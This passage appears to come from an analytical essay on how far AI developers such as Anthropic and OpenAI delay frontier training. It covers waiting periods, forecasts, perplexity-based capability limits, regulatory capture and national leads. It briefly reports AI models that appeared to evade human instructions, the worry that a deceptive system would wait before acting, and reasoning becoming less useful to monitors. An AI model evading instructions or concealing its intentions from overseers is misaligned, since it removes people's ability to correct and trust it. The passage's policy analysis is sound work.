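| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Under way | At least 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
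| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in capabilities research | Adopted as an experiment | 14 days per model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| The same kind of wait, required by law | Proposed | 60–90 days per model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period gains more because it recurs with every new model and keeps each one from speeding up work on the next. But the figures in the last two rows assume that developers observe the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The estimate for the legal wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small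 improvement. Lifland describes both figures for the legal wait as highly uncertain.

The model estimates only how much later the danger arrives. Six weeks with 100 more people working on alignment and engineers making the AI harder to steal could be worth more than two or three days of doing nothing. How much more depends on results that Anthropic doesn't have yet.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay sets a developer back. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement to a forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Amodei suggests a better check in his essay, where he proposes giving outside evaluators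 roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

### How the forecasts compare

Even if the whole six weeks counts as delay, it is less than half of the three months at the bottom of Christiano's range. By the AI Futures Project's measure, the delay is a few days. Only the proposed legal wait, which would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, comes close to his forecast. The forecast could still prove right, because developers may delay for much longer as AI becomes more capable. So far, though, events look most like the outcome he feared, in which people accept the risk and delay only a little.

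He was more clearly right that prominent failures would matter. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that pressure to slow down has grown since AI models appeared to evade human instructions. These models acted before success was almost certain, whereas Alfour had expected a dangerous system to wait. A model that did wait would have given no such warning, so Alfour's worry about the most deceptive systems remains.

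It is much harder to say who was right about investment. A transfer of 100 people would be 5% of a technical staff of 2,000 but 2% of a staff of 5,000, and they would join others already working on safety. OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring applies to an undisclosed share of its computation. The answer also depends on what counts as alignment work. The commenter who told Christiano in 2026 that companies' alignment work was mostly ordinary reinforcement learning was making roughly the objection Christiano had expected from Alfour. Someone who accepts that objection could put the true share close to Alfour's range, however much the companies spend.

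### Should a company stop alone?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. Suppose six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress ceased during each wait, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to four weeks is lower still. Häggström objects most strongly to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer waits unless competitors do too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or prevent it. He therefore wants developers to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger.

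A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Amodei with a rough calculation. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic leading, but only a 60% chance with someone else leading, Anthropic would make matters worse by stopping alone.

This leaves out the possibility that others would follow. Let *q* be the chance that a unilateral stop leads every developer to stop, and suppose that things would then go well 95% of the time. The chance of a good outcome after stopping is

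0.60 × (1 − *q*) + 0.95 × *q*

which exceeds 80% only if *q* is above about 57%. Few people would think that likely. But if Anthropic's leadership raised the chance of a good outcome from 60% to only 65%, a *q* of about 14% would be enough. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much safer the world is with a particular company in front.

Amodei defends leading as a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but doesn't think it justifies leading, because Anthropic's best practices are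 still "woefully inadequate" and its race for the lead pushes others to race too. If Mowshowitz is right, the gap between 80% and 60% favors Anthropic too much, and stopping looks better.

### Agreed limits on capability

Companies could avoid falling behind a rival by all accepting the same limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman co-signed, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards work.

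Altman and Brockman would limit a system's abilities even if someone solved the problem that Christiano set. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". If every developer obeys the same limit, a careful one can give up ability without falling behind the others.

The limits need a measure of capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gives to the *i*th word of a text after reading the words before it, then over *N* words

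loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in AI comes mostly from better next-word prediction, and that developers could use perplexity, a measure of that prediction, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

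Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures the model before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game. Finally, limiting loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover. This could weaken the limit and also make safety harder, since more reinforcement learning may make models' written reasoning less useful to monitors.

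*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Vladimir Ivanov, gives some evidence of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among downloadable reasoning models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If capability normally rose by 10 points a year, it would rise by about 5 under a perplexity limit. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models. He treats halving the pace as the most that a limit could achieve, because companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by putting more effort into everything else. Halving the pace would still be a far larger effect than a six-week delay. Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, so somebody would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to which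 level of human ability.

### Who gains from the rules?

Companies that ask for regulation can be suspected of wanting rules that suit them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In September, Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of the two essays, that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought charges of hype and regulatory capture.

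In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial races make AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for everyone to slow down. It went public in November and raised $81 billion.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some of the proposals better than others. Mandatory risk assessments and audits cost a small company relatively more than a large one, and a freeze on capability would preserve the leader's advantage. A waiting period would work against the leader, because it applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones, and the leading company is the most likely to have one. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the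 new rules. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite. Karpf's concern about who sets the pace still applies, and is a reason to give the decision to a regulator that the companies don't control.

### How much delay can a lead pay for?

Amodei's figures suggest how long a delay a company will accept on its own. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait but asked for a law requiring the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. If each generation of models took a year to develop, a six-week delay would add about 12% to development time, and OpenAI's 11 days would add about 3%. These delays are more than token, but both companies were near the front of the race when they accepted them, and a company struggling to keep up might accept much less.

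A developer that delays alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company can wait at most a few months before a rival passes it. If all the American companies waited together, they might have up to a year. A longer delay would need an agreement with China or some way to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other means of restraining China, which could extend the American lead, while theft or copying of American models would shorten it.

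The same arithmetic applies to an expensive alignment method. If training costs halve every year, no American company could alone adopt a method with the 100% tax that ARC considers acceptable without losing its place, and if all of them adopted it, they might still lose their lead over China. If costs halve every three months, a company with a four-month lead could adopt it and stay slightly ahead.

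How much agreement is necessary depends mostly on how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about international coordination in the second essay. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. But if Lifland is right about the time needed and Christiano is right that even a four-year delay is unlikely, slowing down probably won't be enough without a more competitive alignment method.

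Governments have made less progress than companies on this kind of agreement. Amodei welcomes a recent White House step to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help each side trust the other's reports, but it doesn't require anyone to train a model more slowly.
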